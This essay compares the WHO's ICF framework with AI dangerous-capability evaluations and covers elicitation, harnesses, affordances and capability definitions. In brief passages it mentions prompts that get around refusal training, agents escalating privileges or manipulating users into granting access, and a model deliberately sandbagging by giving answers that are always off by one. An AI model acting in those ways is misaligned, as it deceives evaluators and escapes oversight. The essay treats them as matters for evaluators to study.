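# Are AI capabilities and harms properties of the model or of the model in its setting? A comparison with the WHO's classification of functioning

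## What does the ICF describe, and what do dangerous-capability evaluations test?

The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (ICF, 2001) is an international vocabulary for describing what people can do, what they do in daily life, and how their surroundings help or hinder them. Health services, statistical offices and disability agencies use it. Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests that AI developers and outside evaluators run to find out whether an AI could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. The two fields have little contact, but they share a difficulty. An ability that shows up in a test may belong to the person or AI being tested, or to that person or AI together with the setting. The ICF records these two separately. Applying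 the ICF to AI is only a proposal, and it is an open question whether AI evaluators would gain by recording them separately too.

In June 1999 Gregory Curry, who fixed boilers in Washington, D.C.'s public housing, lost his right leg below the knee to diabetes. His health plan paid for the amputation. In August he asked for an artificial leg so that he could continue physical therapy and return to work, but the plan refused because its contract with the city did not cover artificial limbs. The leg cost $5,200. Curry had no savings and could not raise the $2,600 down payment, so he spent the next six months at home on crutches. "It's the situation that has you handicapped," he told *The Washington Post*, which reported in a February 2000 headline that the insurer had since approved the leg. The approval changed whether he would have a leg to walk on, while his amputation stayed the same.

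The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises the US government, later used the story as a teaching example. Its *A Case from the Washington Post and Corresponding ICF Codes* (2017) sets four entries beside the newspaper text. One entry describes Curry's body, recording the missing lower leg as a complete impairment of body structure. The other three record the insurer's refusal as a severe barrier in the environment, life on crutches as a severe limitation of activity, and absence from work as a complete loss of participation.

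### The medical model and the social model

Before the ICF, people who worked on disability tended to explain a case like Curry's in one of two ways. In the medical model, disability is a problem of the person, caused directly by disease or injury. The remedy is professional treatment to cure the patient or help them adjust. In the social model, disability is a collection of conditions, many of which society creates. The remedy is to change buildings, rules and attitudes, and disability becomes a political issue of human rights.

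A purely medical account of Curry's case includes the amputation but cannot explain why his prospects improved in the winter without new medical treatment. A purely social account explains the improvement but not why he needed an artificial leg. The World Health Organization (WHO) built the ICF as a synthesis of the two, which it calls "biopsychosocial". In this view, disability results from the interaction between a person's health condition and their circumstances.

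The ICF replaced a simpler scheme, the International Classification of Impairments, Disabilities and Handicaps (ICIDH), which the WHO published for trial use in 1980. The ICIDH had three levels, in which an impairment of the body led to a disability and the disability led to a social handicap. Critics objected that causes ran in only one direction and that the environment had no place of its own. The WHO began a revision in 1993 and tested drafts with some 1,800 experts in more than 50 countries. Disabled Peoples' International, an organization of disabled people, took part throughout. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, endorsed the ICF on 22 May 2001. The ICF dropped the word "handicap" and kept "disability" as an umbrella term for problems at every level. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Health Classifications Update #8* (2025) describes a new release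 of the ICF's online browser and a reference guide still in preparation.

### The parts of the classification

The ICF has one part for functioning and another for context. The part on functioning begins with body functions and body structures. Body functions are the physiological functions of body systems, including psychological ones, so memory is a body function, as are sight and muscle power. Body structures are anatomical parts such as limbs and organs. A significant deviation or loss in either is an impairment.

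The levels above the body are activities and participation. An activity is a task or action a person carries out, such as walking or writing. Participation means taking part in a situation of ordinary life, such as holding a job or going to school. A single activity usually draws on many body functions. The World Health Organization's *How to use the ICF* (2013), a practical manual, gives the example of walking, which requires balance, muscle force, mobile joints and control of movement, and also decent roads and footpaths.

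Activity and participation are hard to separate. Speaking, for example, is both something a person does and a way of taking part in social life. The WHO therefore put both into one list of nine chapters, which covers areas such as learning, communication, mobility, self-care, work and civic life. It gave users four ways to divide the list, and its manual now recommends treating every item as both an activity and a form of participation.

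The part on context covers environmental and personal factors. Environmental factors are the physical, social and attitudinal world in which people live. The ICF's five chapters on them cover things as varied as a wheelchair, a steep hill, a helpful sister, a neighbor's prejudice and an insurance rule. A factor that improves functioning is a facilitator and one that limits it is a barrier, and the same object can be either. A curb cut without textured paving helps a wheelchair user but endangers a blind pedestrian, who can no longer feel where the sidewalk ends. The absence of something can also be a barrier, as with the service that Curry's plan did not provide.

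Personal factors include age, education, habits and past experience. The WHO acknowledges that they matter but does not classify them, because they vary so much between societies.

The ICF's units are categories of functioning. A coder uses them to describe a person's situation at a given moment, not to sort people into types. The full version has 1,424 codes, but the WHO expects a typical case to need between 3 and 18.

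### Capacity and performance

For each item on the activities and participation list, a coder can enter two separate judgments. Performance is what a person does in their current environment, including any aids, helpers and obstacles. Capacity is the highest probable level of functioning the person could reach in that domain at that moment. These meanings are narrower than the ordinary ones in AI research, where people speak of a model's performance on a benchmark.

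Measuring capacity requires a standard environment. If a clinician compared how well two patients walked on their own streets, one in a flat city and the other in a hilly one, the result would partly reflect the difference between the cities. To remove that effect, the WHO asks assessors to adjust for the environment in the same way for all people in all countries. The standard environment may be a real place, such as the test room where clinicians usually assess walking. Where no such place exists, assessors may assume an environment and treat its effect as the same for everyone.

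By default, clinicians also assess capacity without assistance, such as a cane, a hearing aid or a helper. The WHO regards the result as the individual's "true ability". A clinician can sometimes observe this easily by asking a patient to put down a walking stick, but cannot safely remove an implanted device or withhold a necessary medicine. The surroundings are also part of some activities, such as getting along with friends, so a clinician cannot test these in an empty room. In such cases, the WHO's manual suggests estimating capacity from earlier records or from repeated observation in different settings.

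A person's performance may be good in one current environment, such as home, and poor in another, such as work. The coder can write a separate profile for each environment or choose the one that matters most for the purpose at hand. Performance depends on an environment's demands as well as its obstacles. The WHO describes two children with similar intellectual impairments. One does well growing up where adults expect little schooling and give the child simple, necessary tasks. The other has more trouble growing up amid competition and high scholastic expectations.

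Much of the scheme's value comes from comparing capacity with performance. The gap between them reflects the difference between the standard environment and the person's own, so it helps identify what could change in the person's surroundings. If performance is worse than capacity, something around the person is holding them back, and it makes sense to look for barriers. If performance is better, the surroundings are making up for a limitation, which removing the support would probably expose.

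### Coding a case

An ICF code has no meaning without a number for severity. A letter and digits identify the category, followed by a point and one or more digits that the WHO calls qualifiers. The same scale applies to impairments, limitations, restrictions and barriers.

| Digit | Problem | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0–4% |
| 1 | Mild | 5–24% |
| 2 | Moderate | 25–49% |
| 3 | Severe | 50–95% |
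| 4 | Complete | 96–100% |

An 8 in the same position means the coder lacks the information to choose a level, and a 9 means the category does not apply. To mark a facilitator, the coder replaces the point with a plus sign. For example, e110+2 records that products or substances for personal consumption, such as a medicine, are a moderate help to the person, while e110.2 records them as a moderate barrier.

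The bands are uneven. "Severe" takes up nearly half the scale, so a step from 2 to 3 could mean a change of anywhere from one to seventy percentage points. To assign the percentages, users have to calibrate the scale against existing measurement tools, as the University of Sydney's *The ICF*, a short guide for researchers, points out.

The WHO's coding guidelines give the example of a man who lost a leg in an accident at work. He walks with a cane, and the sidewalks in his neighborhood are steep and slippery. The relevant category is d4500, walking short distances. The d stands for activities and participation, the 4 for the chapter on mobility, the 50 for walking, and the final 0 for distances under a kilometer. *d450 Walking*, an entry in REHADAT, a German information service on disability and work, defines the parent category as moving along a surface on foot, step by step, with one foot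 always on the ground.

Performance comes first after the point. On his own streets, with his cane, the man has moderate difficulty, which is a 2. Capacity comes second. On a flat, dry floor without the cane he would have severe difficulty, which is a 3. His code is therefore d4500.23. (The WHO's printed example has a 3 for the moderate restriction as well, but this is a slip, since moderate is 2 on its own scale.)

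To describe the case fully, a coder would add entries from the other components. The missing leg is coded s750.41, where s750 is the lower extremity, 4 means a complete impairment, and 1 means total absence. The cane falls under e120, products and technology for mobility, and the sidewalks fit best under e160, land development. The WHO's example gives no degrees for these two. If the coder judged the cane a substantial help and the sidewalks a moderate obstacle, the entries would be e120+3 and e160.2.

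The man's performance is better than his capacity, even though his streets are worse than the clinic floor, because the cane helps him more than the sidewalks hurt him. To separate the two effects, the coder can add an optional third digit for capacity with assistance. Suppose the clinician gives him back the cane on the flat floor and finds only mild difficulty. The code becomes d4500.231. The cane improves his rating from 3 to 1, and the street worsens it from 1 to 2. A city engineer could act on that second change, which can't be seen in the two-digit code. The WHO uses the same three digits for a person without vocal cords, who has moderate difficulty speaking in daily life, severe difficulty without a speech device and mild difficulty with one. A fourth optional digit covers performance without assistance.

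The NCVHS coding of Curry is incomplete. His entry for getting around has a single digit after the point, which under the WHO's final rules stands for performance. It shows that he was doing badly on crutches, but not how well he could have walked in a standard setting with an artificial leg, which is what he and his insurer were disputing.

The record can also describe the test setting. One of the WHO's conventions is to attach environmental codes separately to the performance digit and the capacity digit, so a later reader knows what the clinic floor was like as well as the street.

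### How the constructs come apart

The WHO instructs users to collect data on each construct independently and to look for links between them afterwards, even though it often seems reasonable to infer one entry from another. A person with weak legs probably walks badly, for example, and a person who walks badly probably has trouble holding a job. But a coder who records a limited capacity to move around must still find out whether the person has a problem moving around in daily life, and may not infer it.

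The WHO supports the instruction with examples in which the inference fails.

| Person | Impairment | Limited capacity | Problem in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child born without a fingernail | Yes | No | No |
| Adult with the skin condition vitiligo, in a place where people mistake it for leprosy | Yes | No | Yes |
| HIV-positive person without symptoms, kept from work by stigma | No | No | Yes |
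| Person with a mobility limitation who has good assistive technology | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Person whose disease reduces daily activity without visible damage | None evident | Yes | Yes |

The HIV example is the hardest for a purely medical view to explain. The person may be fully able to work, with no limitation that a physical examination would reveal, yet has no job because of what other people believe. In a variant, a healthy man without the virus works with AIDS patients, and his acquaintances avoid him because they suspect he has caught it.

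A restriction in daily life can also produce a new impairment or limitation. Limbs that a person does not use lose muscle, and long stays in institutions can erode social skills. The 1980 scheme did not account for these cases because it treated causes as running in only one direction.

Similar outcomes can also have different causes. The WHO describes several people with paralysis or limited mobility whom an employer turns down. One cannot use a manual keyboard, and the workplace has no voice recognition software. Another could do the job, but the employer has already filled its quota for disabled staff. A third could also do the job but uses a wheelchair, and the building has no wheelchair access. The WHO does not code this third case, but under its rules the code would be something like d850.40, which means a complete problem in performing paid employment and no problem in capacity. The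 three cases would look alike in a record of performance alone, although the first person needs software, the second a change in hiring policy and the third a ramp.

### What AI evaluators test

AI evaluators distinguish between a model, a system and a harness. A model is the trained network, identified by its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People who use a chatbot are using a system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, memory, filters and interface. A developer can quickly alter a system without changing the model's weights, for example by adding web search or tightening a filter. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. For example, it might run a command that the model has generated and return the output for the model to use in its next step.

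A small dangerous-capability evaluation might test whether a new model can break into computers. Evaluators build a practice network with known weaknesses and hide a secret file on its innermost machine. They connect the model to a harness with a command line, set a limit on time or spending, and let it try 20 times. If it retrieves the file in six of the runs, its score is 30 percent. That score depends on the model, but also on the harness, the time or spending limit, and the particular weaknesses in the practice network.

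A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have failed to bring it out. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means trying to get the best result a model can give. They rewrite the instructions, improve the tools, allow more attempts, and sometimes train the model further so that it stops refusing. Someone who gets hold of the model later may try all of these things, so evaluators who tried none of them could underestimate the risk.

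A model that can write an attack program may refuse when a user asks for one. A model's propensity is what it tends to do, among the things it can do, so an evaluator who counts a refusal as a failure has mixed propensity into a test of capability. The ICF offers little help here, because the WHO tells coders to leave out free choices. If a person decides not to befriend the neighbors for reasons unrelated to health, that is not a problem of functioning and gets no code. AI evaluators cannot leave out propensity, because an AI that could sabotage its user's work but never does is a very different product from one that sometimes does.

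Developers use the results to decide whether and how to release a model. In a common arrangement, the developer sets in advance a level of ability it considers dangerous, then tests the model before release. If the model falls clearly short of that level, the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. If the model reaches the level, or the evaluators cannot rule out that it does, the developer adds protections, restricts access or holds the model back.

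That decision applies a result from one environment to another. The evaluators observed a model in a practice network, using a harness they had built, with nobody defending the machines. After release, the model will run inside a product with filters. Its users will vary widely in skill, and some may build better harnesses than the evaluators did. The targets will also differ, and some will have defenders. Similarly, a clinician who watched Curry on a test-room floor would not have known from that whether he would be back at work among the boilers by spring. The WHO's instruction would have required the clinician to ask about Curry's insurance.

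A dangerous-capability score resembles a measure of capacity because evaluators look for the highest level a model can reach in a controlled setting. But clinicians who assess capacity normally take aids away, while evaluators supply as many as they can. Evaluators have little choice, because a model without a harness only produces text and cannot run a command. When a developer reports that a model can break into a network, is that a fact about the model or about the model with its tools, budget and target? Would anyone decide differently about release if evaluators recorded these separately, as the ICF's coders do with the man, the cane and the street?

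## How could the ICF's layers be matched to an AI system?

An ICF record always describes a person, so AI evaluators who want to borrow the ICF's layers must first decide who or what their record will describe. There are two sensible choices. The record can describe the AI and treat the tools, users and rules around it as its environment, which is called here the AI-subject mapping. Or it can describe a human, as the WHO intended, and treat the AI as part of that person's environment, which is called here the human-subject mapping.

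Treating the AI system as the subject is easily confused with treating its user as the subject, because both can describe the same event. Suppose a companion chatbot keeps a lonely man talking until four in the morning. An assessor would record good performance in its role if the chatbot is the subject, but a barrier to sleep if the man is. Words such as "performance" and "barrier" are therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which subject they apply to.

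As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an evaluation of an AI system based on either mapping of the ICF. The closest work is about software that makes decisions about disabled people. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) describes hypothetical AI tools for setting priorities in healthcare and for reviewing evidence for benefit claims, each designed under three models of disability. The choice of model determines what a tool can find in the same medical file. A tool based on the medical model would look for impairments, one based on the social model for functional limits and environmental barriers, and one based on a "relational" model for documented support needs. But the paper applies these models to the people in the files, not to the AI.

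### The AI as the subject

| ICF layer | Counterpart in an AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Body structures | Architecture and weights | The trained network itself |
| Body functions | Component skills | Recalling a detail from a long document |
| Activities | Tasks | Finding a flaw in a program |
| Participation | A role in a workflow or institution | Handling a company's refund requests |
| Environmental factors | Tools, users, safeguards and laws | A web browser, a content filter, a licensing rule |

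Researchers already work on single rows of this table without mentioning the ICF. For component skills, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes demand annotation, which regroups existing benchmark results by the mental abilities behind them instead of by subject. This produces a profile of the bare model, which in ICF terms is a record of body functions. The paper notes that working agents use external memory, planning modules and tools to make up for what the model lacks, so the profile does not describe them.

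Nobody can observe a component skill directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes reporting how well a system does on a test from inferring the hidden abilities that explain differences between scores. Clinicians have the same problem with mental functions such as memory, which they can only infer from standardized tests and behavior. The World Health Organization normally forbids coders to infer one entry from another, but it makes an exception for these functions.

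*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) and the ICF use "performance" differently. The paper uses "competence" for having a capability and "performance" for showing it successfully, so a model that solves a problem in the laboratory has performed. An ICF coder would treat the same result as evidence of capacity.

*Harder Than the Task* (2026) draws a distinction close to the ICF's distinction between activity and participation. It separates the difficulty of a task from the difficulty that an organization adds, which arises because knowledge is scattered among colleagues, authority is unequal, interests conflict, one person's work waits on another's, and conditions change midway. An agent that can issue a refund may still fail as a refund clerk because it does not find out whose approval it needs. The paper treats technical and organizational capability as separate dimensions,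 so progress on technical benchmarks need not mean progress in organizational capability. The match with the ICF is inexact because organizational capability is an ability of the agent, whereas participation is what the agent actually takes part in. An agent with excellent organizational skills would have no participation if the firm that owned it gave it no work.

AI safety researchers have their own term for the environment, "affordances", which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system, such as an email account or the power to create cloud accounts. The term covers much of what the ICF would call facilitators, but it has no ready counterpart for barriers, which the ICF's list gives the same weight as facilitators.

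### The affected person as the subject

The mapping requires no analogy when the subject is a human. The ICF's chapter "Products and technology" covers human-made products in a person's immediate environment, and its category for education includes ordinary computer software, so a pupil's chatbot belongs there. A chatbot specially adapted for pupils with dyslexia would go in the neighboring category for assistive products.

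Some AI systems belong elsewhere in the ICF. When a benefits agency uses a model to sort claims, the claimant may never use the model, so it fits better in the chapter on services, systems and policies, which covers the administration of eligibility rules. People turn to a companion chatbot as they might to a friend, but the chapter on support and relationships lists relatives, friends, strangers, caregivers and pets, so a coder would have to classify the chatbot as a product.

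Harm can then be recorded as an impairment of body or mind, a limitation of activity or a restriction of participation. What journalists and researchers call "AI psychosis" may be an example of impairment. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) defines it as the onset or worsening of psychological symptoms after intense or prolonged use of generative AI, and acknowledges that no agreed diagnostic criteria exist. An ICF coder could record the disturbed thinking as an impairment of a mental function without waiting for a diagnosis. The record wouldn't show that the chatbot caused the symptoms, because the definition requires only that they come after such use, and the ICF is deliberately neutral about causes.

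An office worker who has relied on AI drafts for years and can no longer write a letter without help would have an activity limitation. For participation, Newman-Griffis and colleagues point to hiring algorithms that may fail to recognize how disabled people work and so keep them out of jobs.

One product can both harm and help the same person. In *Living in an Algorithmic Error* (Forlano, 2026), a design researcher with type 1 diabetes describes a "smart" insulin pump that adjusted its own dosing and kept her alive. In July 2019 it gave her 286 alerts and alarms. Only 65 concerned an urgent medical problem, while the other 221 were about looking after the machine. A glucose reading of 80 counted as normal, but 79 set off an alarm, sometimes at night. Over four years she came to fear sleep. The ICF lets coders attach environmental factors to each entry separately, so they could record her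 pump as both a facilitator of metabolic function and a barrier to sleep, whereas a single verdict on whether it was safe would leave out one of these effects.

Health researchers already sort people's accounts of their surroundings into facilitators and barriers. In focus groups with adults who have an inflammatory muscle disease, *Functioning in adult patients with idiopathic inflammatory myopathy* found that each of the five factors patients mentioned most, including everyday products and technology, came up as both a facilitator and a barrier. *First Insights into Barriers and Facilitators*, a set of case studies of people with multiple sclerosis, counted 184 references to facilitators and 129 to barriers. Barriers made up 17 percent of the references in one interview and almost 60 percent in another. Neither study concerned AI, and both were small, but they give reason to doubt that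 a coder could rate a chatbot as a facilitator or a barrier without specifying the user.

*Intelligent environments for all* comes closer to an evaluation standard. It proposes that technology can improve well-being, especially for older people and people with functional limitations, only if it supports human functioning as the ICF defines it. The paper is about homes and other places with built-in computing, but a developer could apply the same test to a chatbot.

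The mapping is also limited because it applies the ICF literally. The ICF covers only restrictions related to health. If a hiring model rejects people because of their race, or a fraudster uses AI to empty a healthy man's bank account, the ICF doesn't cover the loss itself. Nor does it cover deaths, which the WHO counts with its classification of diseases. A record with a human as its subject requires someone who has already encountered the AI. It can describe harm after release, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs some account of how a capability would lead to harm.

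### Mismatches between layers

The WHO's examples of layers that diverge can test the AI-subject mapping. If the mapping is sound, the layers should diverge in the same ways in AI systems. The AI cases below are hypothetical.

| Mismatch | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| An impairment with no further effect | Child born without a fingernail | A model miscounts the letters in a word but writes working software |
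| An impairment, full capacity and a problem in performance | Adult with vitiligo among people who fear leprosy | A model words its correct answers so oddly that hospital staff ignore them |
| A problem in performance alone | HIV-positive worker kept out by stigma | A model can compose and send email, but its operator has given it no mail access |
| Limited capacity, no problem in performance | Person who gets around well with assistive technology | A model gets long multiplications wrong by itself but has a calculator |
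| Limited capacity and performance, no evident impairment | Person whose disease reduces daily activity | A model passes every test of component skills but loses its way in week-long projects, in the laboratory and at work |

The email case matters for safety because someone who looked only at the system's record in use would see no phishing emails and might conclude that it could not write them. That conclusion would fail once an administrator granted mail access, even though the model had not changed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses the same example to argue that an AI system cannot exercise a capability without the access it requires.

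The calculator case has the opposite problem, because a test of the bare model would miss an ability that the working system has. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formalizes this by representing a system's abilities as a set A and computing the closure cl(A), which contains everything the system can reach by combining them. The closure must be recomputed whenever an operator adds or removes a tool. Suppose an agent can read a customer database, and its operator then lets it post to public websites. Neither ability alone leaks the data, but the new closure includes a leak because the agent can combine the two.

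The WHO also describes influence in reverse, as when unused limbs waste away. This fits AI systems poorly, because a released model's weights do not weaken when one of its abilities goes unused. The environment can affect the weights of the next version, but only if the developer chooses to train it on records of use.

Apart from this, the mismatches apply well to AI systems, and so does the WHO's rule that each entry needs its own evidence. An evaluator can follow that rule without believing that a neural network resembles a body.

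### What new definitions can repair

The WHO required that definitions in the ICF "must not be figurative or metaphorical, but operational." An evaluator who adopts the AI-subject mapping therefore has to specify what observation would show that each term applies, and several of the terms have to change to fit an AI system.

The ICF's severity scale would need changing for AI systems because it measures only problems. A score of 0 means no problem, so an ordinary walker and an Olympic race walker both score 0. A model that equals a professional hacker and one that far surpasses every professional would also get the same score, though evaluators care very much about the difference. The fix is simple in principle, because the WHO lets users develop scales for the positive side of functioning. But the WHO did not write one, so evaluators would have to define each step themselves.

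A barrier can be desirable when the subject is an AI system. The WHO tells coders to judge environmental factors from the standpoint of the person in the record. If the AI takes that person's place, a content filter is a barrier and a trick that gets past the filter is a facilitator, even though the trick helps attackers and is a danger to everyone else. Evaluators can keep both words if they use them only for what raises or lowers the system's achievement, and record separately who gains. When performance falls short of capacity, a rehabilitation worker would look for a barrier to remove, but an AI evaluator may have found a working safeguard and should ask how long it will hold. The evaluator can use the WHO's questions about barriers, which cover how often a barrier hinders the subject, how much, and whether the subject can avoid it.

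The lack of a norm is a bigger problem. ICF coders judge impairments against the statistical norm for humans, and limitations against people without the health condition, but models have no such population. If evaluators used last year's models as the norm, the norm would move each year, and an unchanged model would appear to decline. Human norms are steadier, but *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* warns that psychological tests for humans often transfer poorly to other agents. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using a fixed threshold, such as whether a model completes a particular attack from start to finish, regardless of what other models or people can do. Many developers already set their danger levels this way. However, the ICF's percentages would then lose their meaning, because the WHO wants users to calibrate them against population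 standards.

Evaluators would also have to say where the subject ends and the environment begins. The ICF counts manufactured things as environment even when they are inside the body, so a cochlear implant is a product, while the ear is part of the person. This rule can't separate an AI from its environment, because every part of an AI is manufactured. In robotics, it is also unclear whether the body belongs to the subject. *Physical AI* (2026) holds that benchmarks become comparable by specifying the task, the embodiment, the assistance and the resource budget, which makes the robot's body one of the test conditions. The natural choice is to count the weights as the subject and everything else as environment. This is a convention, but it is clear, and it lets readers see which results might change when a developer replaces the harness.

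### What remains unsolved

Clinicians can agree to test people on a flat, dry floor, but AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. A committee could pick a standard harness and budget, which would improve comparisons between models, but it is less certain that a neutral setting exists. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluators should study generative AI as a system of machines, people and institutions, and that a prompt helps to produce the answer it seems to reveal. In May 2022 she asked LaMDA, a Google model, how important family was, and small changes in wording, such as "not important" for "unimportant", produced divergent answers. The test concerned professed values in a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence about whether a current model can break into a network. But if Johnson is right in general, standardizing the setting would select one of many possible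 results rather than uncover an ability that already existed.

Adversaries make performance even harder to observe. A clinician can visit a patient's home, street and, if they have one, workplace. A released model runs in thousands of settings at once, and an attacker looks for the one where it is most dangerous, or builds one and keeps it secret, so no coder can observe the model's performance there. Evaluators can estimate what the model would do with the best tools that an attacker with a given budget could assemble. This estimate is useful, but the ICF has no entry for forecasts of this kind.

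An agent may also change its own environment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that an agent that controls cloud credentials could allocate resources to itself or escalate its privileges, and that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. People change their surroundings too, and the WHO allows coders to repeat a record over time, but a monthly record would come too late for an agent that acts within seconds. Evaluators could list "obtaining further access" among the activities and test it like any other. This would help, but the environment recorded in every other entry would be accurate only until the agent changed it.

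The ICF's coding does not show how tools combine, because a coder gives each environmental factor its own digit. In the database example, a coder would find little to worry about in either form of access alone, and the record would not show the danger of combining them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* handles this case by checking combinations against a list of forbidden ones, but that is a different kind of record from the ICF's.

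Finally, AI systems have no clear counterpart to the health condition, which an ICF record presumes and the WHO names using a separate classification. The most direct attempt at one is *M-CARE* (2026), which sorts 20 case reports of misbehaving models into five categories by cause. It distinguishes problems in the "Shell", which a developer might fix by rewriting a prompt, from problems in the "Core", which may need further training. *M-CARE* describes its classification as provisional. The ICF would count Shell conditions as part of the environment, so treating them as health conditions would blur the separation that makes the ICF attractive.

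Using the names of human disorders for AI systems would require much stronger evidence. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets three conditions for saying that a machine's state corresponds to a human psychiatric process. The machine's history must have caused a change in it, the change must be explainable only by a process that machines share with people, and that process must be the one in question rather than a rival. Meeting these conditions takes a comparison, the exclusion of other explanations, and an experiment for which the competing theories predict different results.

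Even a perfect catalogue of AI disorders would not provide a counterpart to the ICF's health condition, because a model that helps someone build a weapon may be working exactly as its developer trained it. The WHO's notion of a health condition is broad enough to include pregnancy and aging, so an evaluator could record the model's version there instead. The version would identify the model but would not explain why it can do what it does, whereas a diagnosis often explains a patient's difficulty.

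### The objection from disability

Some disability scholars would object to making the comparison at all. In *Embracing Ava* (2026), an essay on the film *Ex Machina*, Chaim McNamee notes that people describe AI by its cognitive deficits, in words such as "hallucination", and rate it by how close it comes to a human they assume is able-bodied. McNamee thinks this echoes how people have disparaged disabled and neurodivergent people. An evaluator who wrote that a model had a "severe impairment" of memory would be describing AI in the same way.

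In the interview *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, Rua Williams of Purdue University objects to the norm itself, arguing that technologists tend to assume a disabled body needs correcting toward the normal and to treat disabled people as outliers to discard rather than as evidence that a system has failed. The AI-subject mapping raises a further worry about how the ICF's terms would be used. The WHO asks that people use ICF information to support participation and to increase individuals' control over their lives. AI evaluators would use the same terms, which disabled people helped write to remove barriers, to decide how tightly to restrict a machine.

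The best reply to these objections is the WHO's rule that an ICF record describes a situation and does not classify the person. An evaluator can copy the record's layout without calling a model disabled or likening a disabled person to a machine. This answers the objection about labeling fairly well, but not the one about wording, because the WHO itself admits that neutral terms don't change people's attitudes.

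Not all disabled scholars want to reserve the word "disabled" for humans. Forlano calls both herself and her pump disabled, "full of flaws and failures". Northeastern University's *Reframing disability as 'a property of both humans and machines'* quotes an earlier article in which she proposed to "understand disability to be a property of both humans and machines." She questions where a problem lies when a person and a device fail together, and has no interest in scoring the device. Her example suggests that the comparison is not insulting in itself, and that much depends on who makes it and why.

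Evaluators can easily avoid most of the offense by writing "the model lacks this skill" and keeping "impairment" and "disability" for people, because the separate entries for skill, task and setting do not depend on those words. When the subject is human, the words are literal and the WHO's ethical rules apply in full. People must know about and consent to the record, and wherever possible they should be able to challenge what a coder writes about them. A company that searched its users' conversations for signs of mental impairment without telling them would break those rules, even if it did so to measure harm.

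## What does it mean for a model to have a capability?

Common definitions of capability don't specify the conditions under which a model must be able to do a task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science written for governments, defines capabilities as the range of tasks or functions an AI system can perform, and how competently it can perform them. But a model may fail a task and then succeed when the user rewords the request. It may also succeed only with scaffolding, which is extra software that helps a system with a task, such as the calculator app the report gives as an example. Whether an evaluator can correctly write "the model lacks this skill" therefore depends on which conditions count.

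### Why reliable success is not enough

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts what philosophers have written about human abilities. Its running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A single answer doesn't show whether he can, because he might have guessed right by luck or got it wrong because the room was dark. One might therefore say that Kevin has the ability if there are some conditions in which he reliably gets the vases right.

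On one view, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt, sampling method and set of tools. Harding and Sharadin call this the "orthodox" analysis and suggest that most people who work on AI assume it. It explains why evaluators put so much effort into elicitation, since failure with one prompt doesn't rule out success with another.

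But reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorized the labels. Or he might be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn. Similarly, if a user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the chatbot can give the correct answer without adding. An evaluator who put the right answer in every prompt would see perfect reliability but wouldn't learn whether the chatbot can add.

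BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Researchers found in 2019 that simple shortcuts explained much of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples where these shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT did much worse. Another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning.

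Coincidence matters less if the concern is harm. Harding and Sharadin note that Kevin would still be useful to an auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has already seen. A model that recites a weapon recipe from its training data may be unable to design a weapon, but the person who asked still gets the recipe. An evaluator needs to rule out memorization when the attack in question would require the model to solve new problems.

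### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin repair the orthodox analysis by adding a condition. Roughly, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Before applying this, an evaluator has to fix which test questions, or queries, represent the task φ and what counts as success. Then a model M is able to do φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions B for which this holds reliably across the queries q:

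T(M, q, B) → S(M, q, B)

Here T means that M's output is best explained as directed at doing φ, S means that M succeeds, and the arrow means "if ... then". The orthodox analysis requires only S, so it counts successes even when T is false.

"Trying" is shorthand for T and does not imply that models have intentions. To detect it, the paper proposes changing the input and checking that the output changes if the difference matters to the task and stays the same if it doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the evaluator rewords the question to ask for "the sum of" the two numbers. A model instructed to output 57 fails because it still gives 57 for 24 and 34. A model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 may output 57 at first, but will probably give a different number after the rewording.

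In a full evaluation, the evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions and discards every output that fails the test for trying. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions. If the evaluator has to discard nearly every output, the evidence is weak.

Separating trying from succeeding helps explain why different methods raise scores. Adding a few worked examples to a prompt can get a model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a model on human ratings often leads it to attempt harmful tasks less frequently, but it keeps the ability to do them. Harding and Sharadin point out that certain prompts get around this training and that a little further training undoes it.

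The behavioral test has limits, some of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. In translation, for example, almost any change to a sentence matters, so the evaluator may find no irrelevant change to make. A worse case for safety is a model that has learned to look weak by adding one to every correct sum. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes the test for trying, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it tried to add and failed. The definition itself gives the right result, because adding is not the best explanation of answers that are always off by one. But the evaluator would have to notice the pattern or examine the model's internal computation. Harding and Sharadin expect such an examination to be necessary in some cases.

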